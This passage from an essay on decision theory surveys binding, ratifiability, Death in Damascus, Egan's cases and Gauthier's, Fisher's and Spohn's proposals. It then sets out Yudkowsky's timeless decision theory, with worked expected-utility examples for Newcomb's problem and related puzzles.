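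But once Row has played not-D, she can't take her move back, and Column would get 4 from U and only 3 from not-U. A resolute chooser thinks that having made the plan gives him a reason to carry it out. A causal theorist disagrees, because breaking the plan now would cause nothing bad. Resolve also requires an earlier plan, so someone who first hears of Newcomb's game after the predictor has left has no resolution to keep. Yudkowsky thinks it would be better still to use an algorithm that gives the same answer whenever you run it, so that you don't need resolve.

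### The Binding Principle

A defender of the standard theories can say that the theories need no repair and that the agent's only problem is that she cannot commit herself. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) takes this view of Satan's Apple, in which Eve accepts every piece of an infinitely divided apple and loses her place in Eden.

They first consider a version in which Eve must decide all at once which pieces to take. Satan argues that, whatever else she takes, she is better off with piece 1 than without it, and that the same holds for every other piece. This is true, but it doesn't follow that she should take them all, since taking none would be better. The inference would be safe if she had finitely many options. For example, if your green pants go best with every possible choice of shirt and shoes, the best outfit must include them.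 But Eve has infinitely many options and no best one, so she can reasonably choose some large finite number of pieces.

When Satan offers the pieces one at a time, what Eve should do depends on whether she can influence her later choices. If she can bind herself, she can commit to taking the first million pieces and no more. If she thinks taking the first piece would cause her to take all the rest, and refusing it would cause her to refuse them, she should refuse it. But if she can't bind herself and her present choice doesn't influence later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she is rationally required to take every piece.

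To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with an infinite number of advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece and concerned only for her welfare. Adviser 37 cannot affect what the others say, so he should tell her to take piece 37. The other advisers should reason in the same way, and together they get her expelled. In Arntzenius and colleagues' view, Eve has made no mistake, and she suffers only because she lacks a useful ability. The ability would have to be very reliable. If she had even a one in ten million chance of accepting each later piece, independently of the others, she would be practically certain to accept infinitely many.

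*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* compares Eve to someone with intransitive preferences, who might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Such a person will pay for a series of trades that leads back to where she started. Eve can be exploited in a similar way, although her preferences have no obvious fault.

Meacham generalises this defence into what he calls the Binding Principle: if a decision theory gives a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, that result does not count against the theory. Under this principle, the transparent boxes and the baseball bets would not count against EDT, because an evidential agent who could bind herself beforehand would do well in both. The "why ain't you rich" objection to CDT would remain, because binding cannot help a causal agent if the predictor acted before she was born. The principle would therefore strengthen one of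 the main arguments against CDT, even though it comes from a defence of that theory.

Meacham rejects the principle because giving an agent the power to bind herself adds options to her problem, which makes it a different problem. Knowing that Eve would be safe if she could bind herself doesn't tell us what she should do when she can't. He thinks people may confuse the principle with a more plausible one, that we shouldn't blame a theory for a bad result if no theory could avoid it without binding. The second principle doesn't help the standard theories, because other rules do avoid these results without binding.

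Meacham constructs one himself, "cohesive decision theory". It evaluates whole strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face:

CoEU(S) = Σ P₀(o : S) × U₀(o)

Here S is a strategy, P₀ and U₀ are the agent's initial credences and utilities, and the colon can stand for either evidential or causal probability. The agent finds the best strategy and performs the act it assigns to her present problem. She does not need willpower or an earlier resolution. Under this rule Eve may stop after a finite number of pieces, and under its evidential version the agent leaves the thousand dollars in the transparent box.

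Meacham finds it arbitrary for the rule to give special authority to whatever credences an agent happened to start with, and prefers the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. Under the rule, the alcoholic in his example should go to the bar, even though she believes she would probably drink there. The rule also leaves open whether to use evidential or causal probabilities. With evidential probabilities, the agent still eats chocolate in Newcomb's Soda, because having a chocolate-eating strategy is a sign of Chocolate Soda. With causal ones, she takes both boxes if the prediction was made before her birth.

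### Ratification

Richard Jeffrey, whose formula EDT uses, tried to repair the theory without appealing to plans. In 1983 he proposed that a rational agent should choose only "ratifiable" acts. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best on the supposition that you have finally decided on it. For an act a and every alternative b, this requires

V(a | decided on a) ≥ V(b | decided on a)

The test separates deciding from acting, since someone could decide to take one box and then reach for both. If the predictor responded to your decision, then once we hold the decision constant, your act gives no further evidence about what is in the box. With a 90% accurate predictor, the values are:

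| Final decision | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| Both boxes | $100,000 | $101,000 |

Someone who has decided to take one box should be confident that it contains the million, and she would do better to take the thousand as well. One-boxing therefore fails the test and two-boxing passes.

In Newcomb's Soda, eating vanilla passes the ratification test and eating chocolate fails, for the same reason. The test can also protect an evidential agent from the researcher who writes about a scandal. If her message depends on what the agent decides, an agent that has decided to pay can infer that there is no scandal, so it would do better to keep its $100 million. Ratification doesn't help with the transparent boxes, because taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever the agent has decided.

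These results depend on the assumption that an act gives no further evidence about the prediction once we know the decision. The assumption fails if the predictor can also foresee last-second slips. Someone who decided on one box and then grabbed both would then have reason to expect an empty box, so one-boxing could be ratifiable.

Even where the assumption holds, ratification doesn't make EDT recommend itself. Before the predictor examines her, an agent who follows Jeffrey's rule would still pay to become a one-boxer, although her rule prohibits one-boxing. Two-boxing is ratifiable because it looks best to someone who has decided on it, but a theory that recommends two-boxing can still fail to recommend itself, because it may not look best to someone choosing a theory.

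### Death in Damascus

Sometimes no act is ratifiable. In a story from Gibbard and Harper, a man knows that Death has an appointment to collect him tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death wrote the name of the city in his book weeks ago, based on a very reliable prediction of where the man would be. The man will die if he goes to the city in the book and live if he goes to the other.

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, assigns a value of 10 to survival and 0 to death. Suppose the man is initially 60% confident that the book says Damascus. Going to Damascus is then worth 4 and going to Aleppo is worth 6, so he sets out for Aleppo. As he grows more certain that he will end up there, he also grows more certain that Death will be waiting. If the prediction is practically infallible, the causal expected utility of going to a city is

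10 × (1 − probability of going there)

When he is sure he will go to Aleppo, going there is worth almost nothing to him and going to Damascus is worth almost 10. If he decides on Damascus, the values are reversed. In Newcomb's problem, the values of one-boxing and two-boxing fall equally as the agent becomes more confident that she will two-box. Two-boxing is always worth $1,000 more, so she never stops preferring it.

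Gibbard and Harper attributed the strangeness to the man's situation, not to CDT. Meacham allows that the instability may do no harm in the original case, since the man still goes to one of the cities. He is more troubled by Reed Richter's version, in which the man starts halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each, and has five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat anyone still in the desert. After a few steps toward Aleppo, the man begins to expect Death there and turns around, and the same thing happens when he heads for Damascus. He wanders back and forth for four hours, until he has to walk to the nearer city. He could have spent those hours resting in a tavern. He can foresee all this and would gladly have bound himself to either destination.

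Letting the man toss a coin would remove the instability. If Death couldn't predict how the coin would land, the man would have a 50% chance of survival. Meacham objects that this is again a different and much easier problem, because the man in the original story is almost certain to die.

### Egan's cases

Andy Egan argued in 2007 that some unstable problems have an obvious answer and that CDT gives the wrong one. In one of them, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them and doubts that he is one, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. He would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Pressing has the higher causal expected utility if Paul relies on his initial belief that he probably isn't a psychopath, but Egan thinks he plainly shouldn't press.

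Joyce (2012) gives figures for another of these cases, Murder Lesion. You have a gun aimed at a despot, Alfred, and have no moral objection to killing him. But there is a brain lesion that makes people both more likely to shoot and more likely to miss. Shooting is worth 10 without the lesion and −30 with it, while holding fire is worth 0 either way. If p is your credence that you have the lesion, the causal expected utility of shooting is

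−30p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 40p

CDT therefore favors shooting when p is less than 1/4. To see how your own choice affects p, suppose that 80% of people who shoot have the lesion, compared with 5% of those who don't, and that you start out 20% likely to shoot:

| Your state of mind | Credence in the lesion | Value of shooting |
|---|---|---|
| 20% likely to shoot | 20% | 2 |
| Certain to shoot | 80% | −22 |
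| Certain not to shoot | 5% | 8 |

You initially favor shooting, but you stop favoring it once you decide to shoot. If you decide against shooting, you become confident that you would hit Alfred, so you want to shoot after all. Neither act is ratifiable, so Jeffrey's test cannot give the answer that Egan wants. Ordinary EDT can, because it assigns −22 to shooting and 0 to holding fire.

Some philosophers deny that these cases refute CDT. Cantwell (2010), in *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory*, argues that Egan describes the situation one way when applying CDT and another, inconsistent way when judging its advice. He accepts, however, that CDT can recommend unratifiable acts and that this is a problem for deliberation. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if the usual Newcomb cases don't refute CDT, Egan's don't either. I think this is right about a causal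 theorist who already accepts that the act with the better prospects can be worse news. But many people who are happy to take both boxes will still hesitate to press Paul's button, and their hesitation needs explaining.

### Deliberating to a standstill

Joyce replies that Egan has you choose before you have used all your information. Your inclination to shoot is evidence about the lesion, and you should take it into account before you act. As you lean toward shooting, p rises, and the two acts tie when it reaches 25%. With the figures above, this happens when you are about 27% likely to shoot. Holding fire looks better if you are more likely to shoot than that, and shooting looks better if you are less likely. On Joyce's account, CDT should give its advice at the tie, where it permits either act.

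This doesn't remove Egan's worry. Someone who reaches the balance and then shoots still has an 80% chance of having the lesion, if the statistics continue to apply to people who deliberate this way. Under Joyce's proposal, CDT no longer requires shooting, but it still permits it.

The idea of balancing comes from Skyrms. His agent again shifts toward the better act as she deliberates, but she now compares acts by causal expected utility. In Death in Damascus, she ends up equally inclined toward the two cities, each worth 5. Arntzenius treats such an end state as a "mixed" decision, which assigns a probability to each act. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that this proposal calculates expected utilities incorrectly in many cases, and tentatively defends Joyce's version instead.

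In other problems, the agent's starting point determines where she stops. In Fusco's example, you live in Hoboken and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A good predictor has left you $10 in Hoboken if she expected you to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected you to go. If you start out 75% sure that you will stay, and the predictor is practically infallible, the values are:

Stay in Hoboken: 0.75 × $10 = $7.50

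Go to Secaucus: 0.25 × $15 = $3.75

Skyrms's procedure makes you more inclined to stay, which makes staying look better still, and you end up with $10. If you had started out more than 40% sure of going, you would have ended up with $15. Both acts are ratifiable, so Jeffrey's test rules out neither. Fusco is sympathetic to a version of CDT in which the agent can consider distant end states and move toward the best one, even if her prospects look worse on the way.

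*Cheating Death in Damascus* presents a harder case from Ahmed. The man can buy a coin whose toss Death cannot predict and use it to choose his city. Suppose the coin costs 0.1 on Fusco's scale, so that buying it is worth 4.9. A causal agent never buys it, because the values of the two cities add up to 10 however he divides his credence between the two entries in Death's book. The better city is therefore always worth at least 5, even at the point of balance. Yet about half of those who buy the coin live, and almost everyone who refuses it dies.

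Before Death wrote in the book, the man would have bound himself to buy the coin. Once Death has written, buying isn't ratifiable, because after deciding to buy, the man would value going to either city at 5, more than he would value buying the coin. More careful deliberation therefore doesn't lead him to follow the rule he would have wanted.

### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

The philosopher David Gauthier starts instead from the rule an agent would want. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compares "straightforward maximizers", who always choose the act with the best consequences for themselves, with "constrained maximizers", who cooperate with people they expect to cooperate in return. Constrained maximizers can find partners because people can read each other's dispositions to some extent.

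The comparison depends on how well they do this. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from the copying example: 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 for defecting against a cooperator, who gets 0. Let p be the probability that two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate, and q the probability that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward one for her own kind and cooperates with him. In all other cases both players defect. If half the population is of each type, the average payoffs are:

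Constrained: 1 + 0.5p − 0.5q

Straightforward: 1 + q

Constrained agents do better than the others if p is more than three times q. For example, if p is 80% and q is 20%, constrained agents average 1.3 and the others average 1.2.

Gauthier concludes that it is rational to be a constrained maximizer, and that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Derek Parfit accepted that it can be rational to acquire such a disposition but denied that this makes the resulting acts rational. If someone credibly threatened to kill your family unless you took a pill that would make you irrational, you should take the pill, but what you did afterwards would still be irrational. Gauthier needs a further reason why a rational disposition should make the acts it produces rational.

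He later gave a narrower account, in which you should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it. The hitchhiker passes this test and pays, since being home and $100 poorer is much better than being left in the desert. Carrying out a threat that has failed to deter does not pass. Suppose the stock-trading agent has resolved to refuse blackmail, and the researcher releases her virus anyway. Refusing would cost the agent $150 million, but without the resolution it would have paid and lost only $100 million, so by this test it should abandon the resolution. A researcher who can foresee this has reason to release the virus.

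### Fisher's critical point

Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory evaluates an act by the disposition it comes from. It evaluates that disposition at what Fisher calls the critical point, the last time before the choice when the agent would have had a natural opportunity to shape her dispositions. In Newcomb's problem, Fisher puts this point before the predictor acts. A disposition to take one box then causes the predictor to fill the opaque box, so the agent should take one box. In the smoking version of Solomon's problem, no disposition the agent could acquire would change her genes, so she may smoke. Neither EDT nor CDT gives both answers.

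Gary Drescher pointed out that an early enough prediction defeats this theory. Suppose the predictor works from a complete record of the universe a billion years ago. If Fisher's agent evaluates her dispositions causally, she finds that none of them can affect that record, so a disposition to take both boxes looks $1,000 better and she takes both. CDT's successor rule fails in the same way against predictions made before the rewrite.

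Fisher can't move the critical point back a billion years, because the agent had no dispositions to shape then. He could instead have her evaluate dispositions by a theory that recommends one-boxing however old the prediction is. But an agent with such a theory could apply it directly to the boxes and wouldn't need a critical point.

### Spohn's decision as a common cause

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, tries to derive one-boxing from causal decision theory. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but came to see the complaint that the predictor rewards irrationality as self-pity. His argument begins with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and you get the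 money whether or not you drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, and since you know this tonight, it seems you can't sincerely intend to drink it.

Spohn thinks the usual causal graph is incomplete because it has a node for the act but none for the decision, which causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. He therefore applies CDT to the decision. Deciding to drink causes you to receive $10,000 and to be ill for a few hours, which is better than getting neither the money nor the illness. For Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so you drink at noon.

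Spohn draws Newcomb's problem in the same way, with arrows from the decision to both the act and the prediction. Deciding to take one box then has the higher causal expected utility, because it causes the predictor to fill the box. He insists that this is still causal reasoning. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he sees no reason to abstain. He would advise against smoking only if the desire itself caused cancer.

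Ellery Eells, who developed the tickle defence, had drawn a similar graph, except that in his some earlier factor causes both the decision and the prediction. Changing the decision then has no effect on the prediction, so the agent should take both boxes. Spohn therefore needs the predictor to have responded to the decision itself. This is reasonable in the toxin puzzle, where the scientist asks for a decision by midnight. But in the standard version of Newcomb's problem, you start deliberating when the boxes are already in front of you, after the prediction has been made.

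Spohn answers that you may have been committed to one-boxing all along, just by being rational, and that deliberation only reveals this to you. He compares the commitment to your belief that no wild polar bears live in Africa, which you probably held before anyone asked. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. A standing commitment could explain how a predictor who met you last week knew what you would do, but it could not have caused a prediction made before you were born.

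Suppose you first hear of Newcomb's problem when the boxes are already in front of you, so you have no earlier plan to keep. The prediction might still be accurate, because someone with enough information about the past could work out how you would later reason. To take one box for the right reason, you would need a rule that accounts for the match between your reasoning and the earlier prediction, without treating your decision as the prediction's cause.

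## How timeless decision theory chooses

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is Yudkowsky's attempt at a decision theory that recommends itself. An agent who follows TDT chooses as if she were setting the output of the computation she is carrying out, wherever that computation or a prediction of it occurs. If a predictor's forecast depends on the same computation as her act, she treats both the forecast and the act as consequences of her choice.

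### Four questions for a failing theory

Yudkowsky did not arrive at this rule by asking which answer to Newcomb's problem sounds more rational. He suggests that we first construct an agent who reliably ends up rich, and then ask whether her way of choosing makes sense as a principle. For repairing a decision theory that has run into trouble, he offers four questions. Applied to CDT, they go as follows:

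1. What algorithm would the agent prefer to her current one? A causal agent who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor would prefer an algorithm that takes one box.
2. Is there a class of problems that the old theory solves and that leaves out the new problem? CDT does well on action-determined problems, and Newcomb's problem is not one of them.
3. Is there a wider class that includes both? Decision-determined problems include every action-determined problem, and Newcomb's problem too.
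4. What algorithm solves the wider class? Gloria's does. She compares decision-types and picks the best.

A causal theorist who thinks only action-determined problems are fair will stop accepting the argument at the third question, because she sees no reason to want a theory that does well on the wider class of problems.

Gloria is only a specification, so Yudkowsky wants a general theory that agrees with CDT on action-determined problems, agrees with Gloria on decision-determined ones, and rests on principles that are attractive in their own right. If such a theory exists, CDT is a special case of it. He expects it to be somewhat counterintuitive, because otherwise nobody would be tempted to take both boxes. He accepts that someone may find problems that defeat his own theory, and hopes they will then ask the same four questions about it.

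### Two calculators

An agent needs a way to work out what Gloria simply knows, and an ordinary causal graph is not enough. Such graphs assume the Markov condition. Suppose two variables do not affect each other, and you know the values of all their common causes but nothing about their common effects. Then you should learn nothing more about one variable from the value of the other.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with dice. He rolls a die, seals a copy of the result in each of two envelopes, and sends one to Mongolia and the other to Neptune. An assistant in each place rolls another die and adds the two numbers. The sums are correlated. If the sum in Mongolia is 10, the number in the envelope is at least 4, so the sum on Neptune is at least 5. But if you have already seen the number in the envelope, you learn nothing more about the sum on Neptune from the sum in Mongolia.

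He then replaces the envelopes with two calculators from the same factory. Both will multiply 678 by 987 and display their answers at the same moment. You have inspected every transistor in both machines, but you haven't done the multiplication. A reliable source tells you the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you give each a probability of 50%.

Two working calculators will not give different answers to the same multiplication, so you would be foolish to pay even 10 cents for a ticket that pays $100 if the one in Mongolia shows 669,186 and the one on Neptune shows 669,168. But you now know everything about the initial state of both machines, so by the Markov condition their displays should be independent. This combination would then have a 25% chance, and the ticket would be worth $25.

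The graph must be missing a common cause, and it can't be a physical one, because you have already inspected everything physical. Yudkowsky adds a node for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each display. When you see the number in Mongolia, you learn the value of this node and can infer what the display on Neptune shows. The node also behaves like an ordinary cause when the machines are unreliable. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a 2009 blog post, he imagines three calculators that multiply 123 by 456. If two show 56,088 and the third shows 56,086, you conclude that the answer is probably 56,088 and that the third machine has a fault.

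Yudkowsky uses the node to represent a gap in your knowledge, which exists because you haven't worked out everything that follows from what you have observed. Someone who knew every logical consequence of her beliefs would not need it. He does not think that the product of two numbers physically causes displays to light up. The node must also stand for a particular computation, such as 678 × 987, which has the same output everywhere. "Multiplication" would be too general, because its output depends on the inputs. Yudkowsky doesn't explain how to assign probabilities to the possible outputs, and suggests that for now we ask a mathematician.

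### Putting the agent in the graph

He next treats the agent's own decision as the output of a computation. Decisions have causes, and we rely on this whenever we predict what other people will do. It is also why medical researchers toss coins to decide which patients get a new drug. If the researchers chose the patients themselves, whatever influenced their choices might also be related to how the patients do.

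To show what this means for Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky imagines Andy, a human mind that runs on a computer, so that other people can copy and rerun it exactly. At 7am, experimenters copy Andy and his surroundings. They play the copy a recorded announcement that the opaque box is already full or already empty, and watch what it chooses. If it takes only the opaque box, they put a million dollars in the real one. At 8am, Andy hears the same recording and chooses. The contents of the box are settled by then, as in the standard problem, but Andy and his copy can no more make different choices than the two calculators can give different answers.

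In the graph, Andy's state at 7am has arrows to his own act and the copy's act, because this state makes them both run the same program. Another node, C, represents the program's output and also has arrows to both acts. The copy's act has an arrow to the box, and the box and Andy's act both have arrows to his winnings. Someone who had inspected Andy completely at 7am, but had not worked out what he would decide, would still expect the two acts to match. The graph therefore needs C for the same reason that it needed a node for the multiplication.

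Bob, a causal theorist, has watched a thousand of these games. When he sees a player take only the opaque box, he confidently expects the player to find a million dollars. On his own turn, he cuts every arrow into his act in his causal graph and calculates that taking one box would get him nothing, since the predictor knows he is a causal theorist and has left the box empty. Yudkowsky objects that Bob has stopped using the graph that let him correctly predict everyone else's results. He also objects that Bob is imagining a world he knows to be impossible, in which a single program gives one output in the predictor's simulation and another in Bob's head.

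A timeless agent also imagines impossible worlds, because her program has only one possible output and every choice she rejects was impossible from the start. Yudkowsky replies that she doesn't know which choices are impossible until she has decided, whereas Bob can see the contradiction while he is still deliberating.

Real predictors would seldom run a perfect copy of the agent, but they may not need to, because a shortcut can sometimes give the same answer. The mathematician Gauss is supposed to have found the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one at a time. If a predictor's shortcut provably gives the same answer as the agent's own reasoning, the prediction can depend on C directly. If the shortcut is reliable but not provably correct, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from C to the prediction and attaches a probability to it. For example, a predictor might simulate Andy in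 rooms of many colors and find that he takes one box in 999 of 1,000 simulations. Andy's actual room is a color the predictor has not tried, but this is unlikely to affect his choice. Yudkowsky admits that this treatment is somewhat ad hoc and suspects that causal graphs are poorly suited to uncertainty about mathematics.

### The formula

The manuscript describes the timeless procedure only in words. Yudkowsky postpones the formal algorithm because he wants to add some steps related to Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* does contain a formula, however, and in the notation used for the other two theories it looks like this:

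EDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

TDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(C = a)) × U(o)

Here C is the output of the computation that the agent is now carrying out, which is the very computation that the third formula describes. The three lines differ only in what the agent supposes when she considers an act:

| Theory | What she supposes | Arrows she cuts |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | She learns that she has done a | None |
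| CDT | Something sets her physical act to a | Those into the act |
| TDT | Something sets the output of her computation to a | Those into C |

To use the third formula, an agent goes through these steps:

1. She draws a causal graph of her situation, with a node for C and an arrow from C to everything that depends on it, including her own act and any copies or predictions.
2. She takes into account whatever she knows about her own initial state, such as her desires and her source code.
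3. For each available act, she cuts the arrows into C, sets C to that act, and recalculates everything downstream.
4. She performs the act with the highest expected utility.

The second step serves the same purpose as the tickle defence. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, another post from 2009, Yudkowsky applies this step to the smoking version of Solomon's problem. A smoker who has noticed her taste for cigarettes learns nothing more about her genes from deciding to smoke.

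Cutting the arrows into C is necessary because the agent is reasoning about her own reasoning. The post was a reply to Gary Drescher, who gave an example of how such reasoning can go wrong. Suppose that act A7 is worth 7 and A6 is worth 6. An agent who knows that she always picks the best act might reason: "Suppose I choose A6. I know that A7 is worth 7, and I always choose the best, so A6 must be worth at least 7." Each step follows, but the conclusion is false. A timeless agent can't make this mistake, because while she supposes that C is A6, she may not draw conclusions about the calculation that led to it. The cut also lets her formula refer to its own result without running itself again and again.

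She may, however, revise facts that depend on C, even if she already knows them. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* applies this to Parfit's hitchhiker, who is safely home and has to decide whether to pay the driver $100. She knows he rescued her, but she also thinks that if her computation had output "don't pay", he would have seen this in her face and left her in the desert. If being rescued is worth $1,000,000 to her, she compares $999,900 for paying with $0 for not paying, so she pays.

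With this formula, a timeless agent chooses as a causal agent would in action-determined problems and as Gloria would in decision-determined problems, as Yudkowsky wanted. In an action-determined problem, C affects the outcome only through the agent's act, so setting C gives the same probabilities as setting the act. In a decision-determined problem, the outcome depends only on the agent's decision-type. Setting C to an act makes her the type of agent who performs it, so if she knows how the problem works, her expected utilities are the same as Gloria's.

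### Newcomb's problem and the twins

In Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, arrows run from C to the agent's act and to the prediction, from the prediction to the box, and from both the act and the box to the payoff. The timeless agent cuts any arrows into C but no others. When she sets C to "one box", there is a 90% chance that the predictor has foreseen it and filled the box. One-boxing is therefore worth $900,000 to her and two-boxing $101,000, so she takes one box. An evidential agent uses the same two figures, because the only link between the act and the box runs through C. A causal agent cuts the arrow from C to her act, so no path leads from the act to the box.

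Yudkowsky has a variant in which a causal agent would pay to avoid learning something. The predictor never errs. It fills the box after watching her choose in 10% of games, and before she chooses in the other 90%. If she doesn't know which kind of game she is in, CDT tells her to take one box, since a 10% chance of causing a million dollars to appear is worth far more than $1,000. The predictor foresees this, so she always gets the million. But suppose that before it makes any prediction, a friend offers to tell her which kind of game it will be. There is a 90% chance that she will hear that the prediction comes first, and she will then take both boxes and get $1,000. With the information she expects

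0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,900

so she should be willing to pay up to $899,100 for her friend's silence. A timeless agent takes one box in both kinds of game and doesn't mind being told. Yudkowsky considers it a terrible sign when a theory has people pay to avoid the truth. A causal theorist can give the reply that defenders of EDT give about Optional Newcomb, which is that the agent would welcome the information if she could bind herself to one-boxing first.

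In the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, C has an arrow to each player's act, and the two acts have arrows to the payoffs. The agent again cuts only the arrows into C:

Cooperate: both cooperate, and she gets 2

Defect: both defect, and she gets 1

She cooperates whether the copy dates from Monday or Wednesday, and whether or not she had a chance to rewrite herself in between, because the copy's act depends on C in every case. CDT's successor rule recommends cooperating only with copies made after the rewrite. She also cooperates with an imperfect copy that matches her choice 90% of the time.

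Yudkowsky presents this as a formal version of "superrationality", an idea of the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Suppose all the players in a game are rational and all know this about each other. Hofstadter thought they should expect to reach the same answer by the same reasoning, so the only outcomes worth comparing are those where everyone does the same thing. Mutual cooperation is better for each of them than mutual defection, so they cooperate.

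TDT makes this more precise by requiring an arrow from C to the other player's choice. Two people can be equally clever without such an arrow. If an opponent will defect whatever the agent's computation outputs, the agent gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she defects. If his choice is uncertain but does not depend on C, defecting gets her 1 more than cooperating whichever he chooses, as CDT implies.

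### The soda and the gum

In the causal diagram for Newcomb's Soda, arrows run from the soda to the million dollars and to the subject's craving, which influences her choice of ice cream. Arrows also run from C to her choice and from her choice to the $1,000 for eating vanilla. A timeless agent cuts the arrows into C, including any from the craving. No path runs from C to the soda, so she gives Chocolate Soda a probability of 50% whichever flavor she considers. Vanilla is then worth $501,000 and chocolate $500,000, so she eats vanilla. An evidential agent uses these figures only before the trial, but a timeless agent still uses them at the ice cream counter, so she would never pay to bind herself to a flavor.

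However, the second step of the procedure assumes that the agent can observe her own desires, and the subject in this trial can't detect her craving. According to *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, an agent who can't observe her own utility function falls outside the theory as formulated. The post also criticizes CDT for using the general rate of the gene when it evaluates smoking, because someone who decides to smoke does not have the average chance of carrying it. If her flavor were still a sign of her soda, a timeless agent with a hidden craving would be open to the same criticism, since she would misjudge her chance of getting the million even though she chose the right ice cream.

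The gum problem has the same structure, with a gene in place of the soda. Arrows run from the gene to throat abscesses and gum-chewing, and from C to gum-chewing only. The agent cuts the arrows into C, which does not change her credence that she has the gene. If that credence is 50%, she calculates, as a causal agent would, a 48.5% chance of dying if she chews and 55% if she abstains, so she chews.

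Yudkowsky asks how chewing gum could remain a sign of the gene once people had read the research. If they were all causal agents, they would all start chewing, and chewing would no longer be evidence of the gene. To keep the correlation, he supposes that people without the gene are evidential agents, who avoid gum, and that the gene makes its carriers follow some other algorithm, X. The gene affects which algorithm a person runs, but not what that algorithm outputs.

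Louie is one of the people who run X. An evidential agent in his place would take avoiding gum as evidence that he probably lacks the gene. Louie sees that if X output "avoid gum", every carrier would avoid gum, so avoiding it would no longer be a sign of lacking the gene. If he knows that he runs X, he also knows that he has the gene. He therefore chooses to chew gum, because his chance of dying is 89% if he chews and 99% if he doesn't.

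The three theories give these answers to the four problems:

| Problem | EDT | CDT | TDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Newcomb's Soda | Chocolate | Vanilla | Vanilla |
| Gum problem | Abstain | Chew | Chew |

Nozick had asked one-boxers to find the difference between Newcomb's problem and Solomon's, and TDT supplies it. In TDT's causal graphs, a path leads from the agent's computation to the million dollars in the opaque box, but none leads to the soda she drank or the genes she has. This difference also explains why the three friends took one box and ate vanilla ice cream.

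### Is the computation the right place to intervene?

The calculator example is a good argument for adding C to the graph, but it doesn't show that the agent should intervene on C. A causal theorist can accept the new node, use it to predict what other people will do, and still cut the arrows into her own act when she decides. Yudkowsky says that his graphs only assign probabilities and that using them doesn't commit anyone to the timeless rule. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* anticipates the complaint that he has assumed one-boxing by deciding that a change in one instance of the computation goes along with a change in the others. It answers with the calculator example again, which supports adding C but not intervening on it.

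Another of his reasons in the manuscript is that a timeless agent can test her predictions by trying something different and will get what she expected, while evidential and causal agents may not. Suppose that abscesses are painful but not fatal, and that an evidential agent without the gene tries chewing gum for a few months. She predicted the high abscess rate of people who chew, but she will have the low rate of people without the gene. If a causal agent takes only the opaque box once, out of curiosity, she is likely to find a million dollars in it, though she predicted it would be empty.

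A causal agent can also lose money by failing to predict her own choice. In Yudkowsky's example, the opaque box was full in 63 of the last 100 games, and she takes this as the probability that it is full now. Besides the usual two options, she can take both boxes and stake $100 on a bet that returns $500 if the opaque box is full. The bet seems to be worth 0.63 × $500 = $315, so she accepts it. But an accurate predictor leaves the opaque box empty for people who take both, and she loses her $100. She can avoid this if, before she acts, she treats her inclination to take both boxes as evidence that the opaque box is empty, as Joyce tells causal agents to do. So the example counts only against causal agents who skip this step.

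Causal theorists have their own test, in which an outside force that the predictor did not foresee presses the "one box" button for a person who was going to take both. CDT implies that she will get nothing, which is correct. TDT implies the same, because the force changes her act but not C. The two theories disagree about whether making a decision is like having someone press the button for you.

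Yudkowsky grants that evidential, causal and timeless decision theory can all be right about the act an agent actually performs, and that they conflict only over what would have happened if she had decided differently. No experiment can settle that conflict, because nobody can observe what would have happened. He therefore thinks we should imagine the alternatives in whatever way brings us the best results. A causal theorist will recognize this as another form of the "why ain't you rich?" argument and will find it no more convincing here.

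Drescher thought that people would need persuading on this point. He called TDT more promising than any other theory he knew of, including the one he had proposed in *Good and Real* (2006). But he preferred to describe it from the standpoint of a physical person who asks what would be true if she acted in a certain way. On this description, EDT, CDT and TDT are three ways of deciding which facts to hold fixed when we suppose an act, and we can ask which is best.

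Drescher's own suggestion, "metacircular decision theory", was that an agent should choose which facts to hold fixed by looking at the results, and repeat this until her choice stops changing. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky answers that the rule she settles on depends on the rule she starts with. A causal agent who begins this process at 7am may settle on the timeless rule for anything that her code affects after 7am, and on CDT for everything earlier. This is CDT's successor rule again, and she would have no reason to change it. Drescher agreed that his proposal was too simple.

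### Determining the past without changing it

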